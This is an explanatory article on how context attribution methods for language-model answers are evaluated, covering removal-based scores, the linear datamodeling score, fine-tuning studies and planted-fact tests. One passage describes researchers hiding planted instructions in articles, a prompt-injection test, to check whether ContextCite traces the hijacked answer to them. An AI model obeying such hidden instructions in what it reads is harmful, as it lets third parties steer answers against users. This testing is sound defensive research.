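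No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores at k = 1, because they put the source whose removal causes the largest drop first, but another method can do better at higher values of k. For example, if the prompt also contains a copy of Source A, leave-one-out gives each of the two copies a score of 0.05 and Source B a score of about 0.1. At k = 2, the test would then remove Source B and one copy, and the answer would hardly change. With ContextCite's linear weights of about 2.0 for each copy, the test would remove both copies, for a drop of 4.0.

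### The linear datamodeling score

Top-ranked removal ignores all the scores below the first few. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses every score, and measures how well they predict what happens when someone removes a random set of sources. Let v₁ to v_m be m random sets of sources to keep, f(v) the probability of the original answer when only the sources in v remain, and g(v) the sum of the method's scores for those sources. Then

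LDS = ρ( f(v₁), …, f(v_m) ; g(v₁), …, g(v_m) )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both lists put the sets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here are four sets from the bridge example. One method uses the leave-one-out scores (4.0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.0 for C). The other uses average attention, with invented values (0.175 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.225 for C).

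| Sources kept | Log-probability of the answer | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2.0 | 4.1 | 0.275 |
| A and C | −2.1 | 4.0 | 0.400 |
| B and C | −6.0 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| C | −6.1 | 0.0 | 0.225 |

The leave-one-out sums are in the same order as the log-probabilities, so their LDS is 1. The four sets rank third, first, second and fourth by attention sum. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. Spearman's formula gives an LDS of 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4.

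Because the LDS compares only ranks, it can be perfect when the sizes of the scores are badly wrong. Suppose the only sources are Source A and its copy, each with a leave-one-out score of 0.05. The scores correctly rank the answer as most probable with both copies, slightly less probable with one, and least probable with neither, so the LDS is 1 even though such low scores make both copies look unimportant.

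### How ContextCite scored

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on ContextCite with answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). The baselines were leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size, and the similarity between sentence embeddings of the source and the answer.

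With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline on the LDS and on the drops from removing the top one, three and five sources. More removals, up to 256, could improve its scores. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran the same tests on four methods. Two were ContextCite and AttriBoT. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts, scoring each part by removing it and by presenting it alone. TokenShapley compares the hidden states of the answer with those of the context. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

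| Method | TyDi QA: top-1 drop | TyDi QA: LDS | HotpotQA: top-1 drop | HotpotQA: LDS | CNN DailyMail: top-1 drop | CNN DailyMail: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.23 | 0.97 | 41.66 | 0.87 | 52.79 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 38.94 | 0.88 | 23.29 | 0.76 | 52.48 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 17.26 | 0.64 | 22.32 | 0.71 | 42.76 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 6.80 | 0.26 |

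ContextCite had the highest LDS on all five data sets and all three models that Trinh and colleagues tested, with values from 0.77 to 0.97. The drops are harder to trust. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and exact leave-one-out cannot produce a smaller drop than ContextCite at k = 1 on the same answers and sources. With Llama, AttriBoT's drop is clearly smaller than ContextCite's on two data sets, but with Qwen3 8B it is much larger on the same two. Either AttriBoT's approximation was poor with Llama or the methods ran under different conditions.

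### Removal tests favour removal methods

ContextCite fits its weights to predict the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well scores do this. Similarly, leave-one-out scores each source by the effect of removing it, and the top-1 drop measures the effect of removing the highest-scoring source. Trinh and colleagues conclude that these tests tend to favour methods built on the same assumptions. TokenShapley's LDS of 0.12 on HotpotQA may mean that the method is bad or that it measures something other than the effect of removal, and the LDS can't show which.

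Other evaluations have the same circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the effects of removing sources as the ground truth both to train AT2's coefficients and to grade the result. Liu and colleagues graded AttriBoT by how well it recovered the sources that had unusually high leave-one-out scores in the large model.

Scoring an attribution method by how well it predicts the effects of removing sources is reasonable if the aim is to predict those effects with little compute. A method could fail to predict removals it has not seen, so succeeding is a real achievement. But these tests can't establish whether removal is the right thing to measure. The effect of removing a source may misrepresent what the model used, perhaps because the altered prompt is out-of-distribution or because the model's reasoning still contains the answer. A method that predicts this effect perfectly will then be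 wrong in the same way and still get a perfect score.

Benchmarks can also hide the problem by leaving out difficult questions. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined repeated information in long documents with visual layouts. One existing benchmark finds the evidence for an answer by masking each part of a page in turn, and it discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions the researchers annotated, the benchmark kept 68% of those whose evidence appeared only once but 37% of those whose evidence appeared more than once. A method that fails on repeated evidence would therefore lose few points on this benchmark.

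### The Aalto study

Even without a copy in the prompt, the model may be able to answer from what it learned in training. To study this, Trinh and colleagues at Aalto University fine-tuned a version of each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on cybersecurity material. Without any passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

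They then built WMDP-Cyber++, a data set of 1,987 questions based on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question comes with six passages, three from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents excluded from it. The researchers cut the documents into passages of 500 tokens and searched each collection with the question and its correct answer as the query. GPT-4o rated ten candidates from each collection for relevance, and the researchers kept the top three. GPT-4o then joined the six shuffled passages into one continuous text, with markers for their origin.

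The study measures sufficiency and necessity by the accuracy of the base model, which has not been fine-tuned:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose the base model answers 40% of questions correctly with no passages, 60% with all six, 50% with only the top passage, and 55% with only the other five. All six passages together add 20 points. The top passage alone adds 10, so its sufficiency is 10/20 = 0.5. Removing it from the six lowers accuracy by 5 points, so its necessity is 5/20 = 0.25. Trinh and colleagues combine the two by taking the square root of their product, here about 0.35.

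The consistency measure is the rank-biased overlap between a method's ranking of the passages in the base model and its ranking in the fine-tuned one. It gives half its weight to whether the top passage is the same, a quarter to the overlap between the top two, an eighth to the overlap between the top three, and so on.

The results for the single top-ranked passage are below. Each cell gives Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B in that order.

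| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Consistency after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 / 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.06 / 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 / 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.37 |

TracLLM did best on sufficiency and necessity combined in seven of nine settings (three models, each with the top one, two or three passages). On Qwen3 32B, its top passage alone produced most of the gain in accuracy, but removing that passage reduced the gain by only a quarter. Overlap between the passages would explain this, and they may well overlap, since the researchers chose all six to match the same question and answer.

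I read the Llama figures as rough. In the full results, every sufficiency and necessity value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one-eighth, rounded to two decimal places. That would happen if having all six passages let the base model answer only eight more questions correctly, and a single question would then move a figure by 0.125. TracLLM's necessity on Llama also falls from 0.75 to 0.38 when the test removes its top two passages instead of one, although removing more evidence should rarely do less damage to the answers.

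The consistency figures, from 0.34 to 0.56, are low. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on average, so AttriBoT on the two smaller models and TracLLM on all three did barely better than chance. The scores of the three removal-based methods also fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. This fits the explanation that removing a passage matters less once the model knows its contents. Confirming that the new knowledge was the cause would also require a version of each model fine-tuned for as long on unrelated text.

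Lastly, Trinh and colleagues tested whether the scores reveal which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. They gave each method a rule for turning its scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage with more than a sixth of the total score counts as new to the model, and the rest count as already known. The rules for ContextCite and TracLLM also account for how well the model can produce the response without any passages. Guessing would get half of the labels right, and the best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama.

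This last test seems unfair to methods that measure which passages a model used. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages and the base model answers wrongly. The fine-tuned model therefore needs none of the six passages, and removing any one may have little effect. The labels record whether a passage was in the training documents, but a model can ignore a new passage or copy from a familiar one. The near-chance results are good evidence that removal scores can't identify where a passage came from, but not that the scores are wrong about what the model used.

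### Is a low score for an unneeded source a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it contains. In their example, a documentation passage states that a command works in version 1 of the data analysis library pandas. A model that learned this in training gives the same answer with or without the passage, so the passage gets a low score. A system that keeps only high-scoring passages may then discard evidence the reader needs. By their standard, a passage deserves a high score if its content contributes to a correct response, even when the model learned the same information in training.

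Cohen-Wang and colleagues had described the same behaviour two years earlier. They said users might find it unintuitive, but that it follows from looking for the sources that caused the answer.

Whether the low score is a failure depends on what the attribution is for. The reader of the pandas answer needs a passage that supports it, and a validator can find one. If the answer came from memory, a high score would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model used the passage. Trinh and colleagues' proposed standard also depends on correct answers, so it has no obvious way to credit a source the model misread, which is the kind an engineer most wants to find.

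But a source that the model used can still get a low score if the model could have given the same answer without it. CREDIT's removal test misses such sources too. These cases are probably common, since Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered passage even when it had the value in memory. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model didn't rely on a source, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues are right that a source it didn't rely on should get a low score.

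### Tests with a known answer

One way to avoid the circularity is to build prompts in which the origin of the answer is known in advance. If Source A gives the false year 1891 and the model repeats it, the year almost certainly came from Source A, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 such items from two sets of questions by replacing the name that answers each question with another of the same type.

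Abbas and colleagues used their planted false values to grade attribution methods. Their labels mark each claim as coming from the passages or from memory. They graded each method by its AUROC, here the chance that its score puts a randomly chosen claim from memory and one from the passages in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
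|---|---|---|
| Change in uncertainty at the disputed value when all passages are removed | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Change over the whole sentence when all passages are removed | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Largest leave-one-out score | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Entailment by the best passage | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |

Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite itself only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 removals per claim. It scored 0.507 (confidence interval 0.413 to 0.605), no better than guessing. They think this is because removing a passage withdraws support from every possible value at once, whereas inserting a false value forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

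The top method in the table is also poor at detecting whether the model used a source, because it mostly detects what the model already knew. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.81 for claims whose value the model could not produce unaided, but only 0.65 for those it could. On all six models, at most 45% of the flagged claims actually came from memory. The method also had to be given the word to examine. When it had to score every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

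The entailment result reported by Abbas and colleagues shows that their validator failed to judge support correctly, as did three other entailment models. The experiment had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Checking whether the passage contained the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Abbas and colleagues take the result as proof that checking support can't detect an answer from memory. That is true of ordinary prompts, where the passage and the memory agree, but their experiment didn't test that case.

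Planted facts need careful construction. At first Abbas and colleagues changed the values in the passages but not in the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that took the year from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Models may also detect the change. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the false value and the true one, along with an objection to the source. Answers from the models below 7 billion parameters never did this.

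Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions instead of facts. In an article, they hid a sentence that told the model, for example, to begin its answer with a particular phrase, and they kept the cases where the attack worked. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. One apparent mistake was probably correct. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

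These results are strong, but an instruction that changes the whole answer is easier to find than a date the model may have already learned in training. Another article contained an instruction to mention 10-ball pool, which changed only a small part of the answer, and ContextCite did not rank that instruction first.

A test can also put the answer in only one source. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) joins part of a story summary to a science passage and asks the science question. Only the science passage contains the answer, and two language models marked the words in it that are needed to answer. A method that gives most of its score to the story is probably wrong. Favouring the science passage doesn't show that a method is faithful, because a search for matching words could also find that passage, and the model may have been able to answer without it.

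A planted fact is better evidence that the model used a passage than removal of the passage or a label marking which passage contains the answer. But it only shows where the model got the value in the altered prompt, and one has to assume that the model did the same with the original. If the model repeats the true value, it may still have used the passage and rejected the change as implausible. The test also needs a detail that can be changed, such as a number or date. About 70% of answers in Abbas and colleagues' main data set shared a number or date with the passages, compared with 16.5% of the longer explanations in ELI5.

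### Judging a claimed attribution

Suppose a system reports that "1883" came from Source A, with a score of 4.0. Someone with access to the model could check the claim as follows.

1. Decide whether the question is about support or use. If it is only about support, read Source A or run a validator that has been tested on similar text. The remaining steps are unnecessary.
2. Find out which model produced the score. A stand-in may agree on the answer and still depend on different sources.
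3. Check whose text it scored. The prompt should be complete and in its original order, and the answer should be the model's own, unedited and with any reasoning included.
4. Compare the score with a baseline. Remove an irrelevant source of similar length, and see whether the method beats a simple search for matching words.
5. Measure the noise. If the method uses random removals, repeat it with new ones. *One Fact, Many Places* found ContextCite's rankings only moderately stable between 64 and 128 removals. Holding back some removals to compute the LDS shows whether the scores can be trusted for this particular answer.
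6. Remove Source A together with any copies, and let the model answer again.
7. Put Source A back, change 1883 to a believable false year everywhere it describes the bridge's opening, including titles, and let the model answer once more.

The last two steps are most informative together:

| Without Source A and its copies | With the false year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The model gives the false year | The model used Source A and needed it |
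| The answer stays 1883 | The model gives the false year | The model used Source A but could have answered from memory |
| The answer stays 1883 | The answer stays 1883 | The year came from memory, or the model rejected the change |
| The answer changes | The answer stays 1883 | Source A affected whether the model answered, or the model rejected the change |

Repeating the false-year test with a smaller change, such as 1885 instead of 1891, can help show whether the model rejected the first change as implausible. If the model's answers can vary between runs, both tests need several samples.
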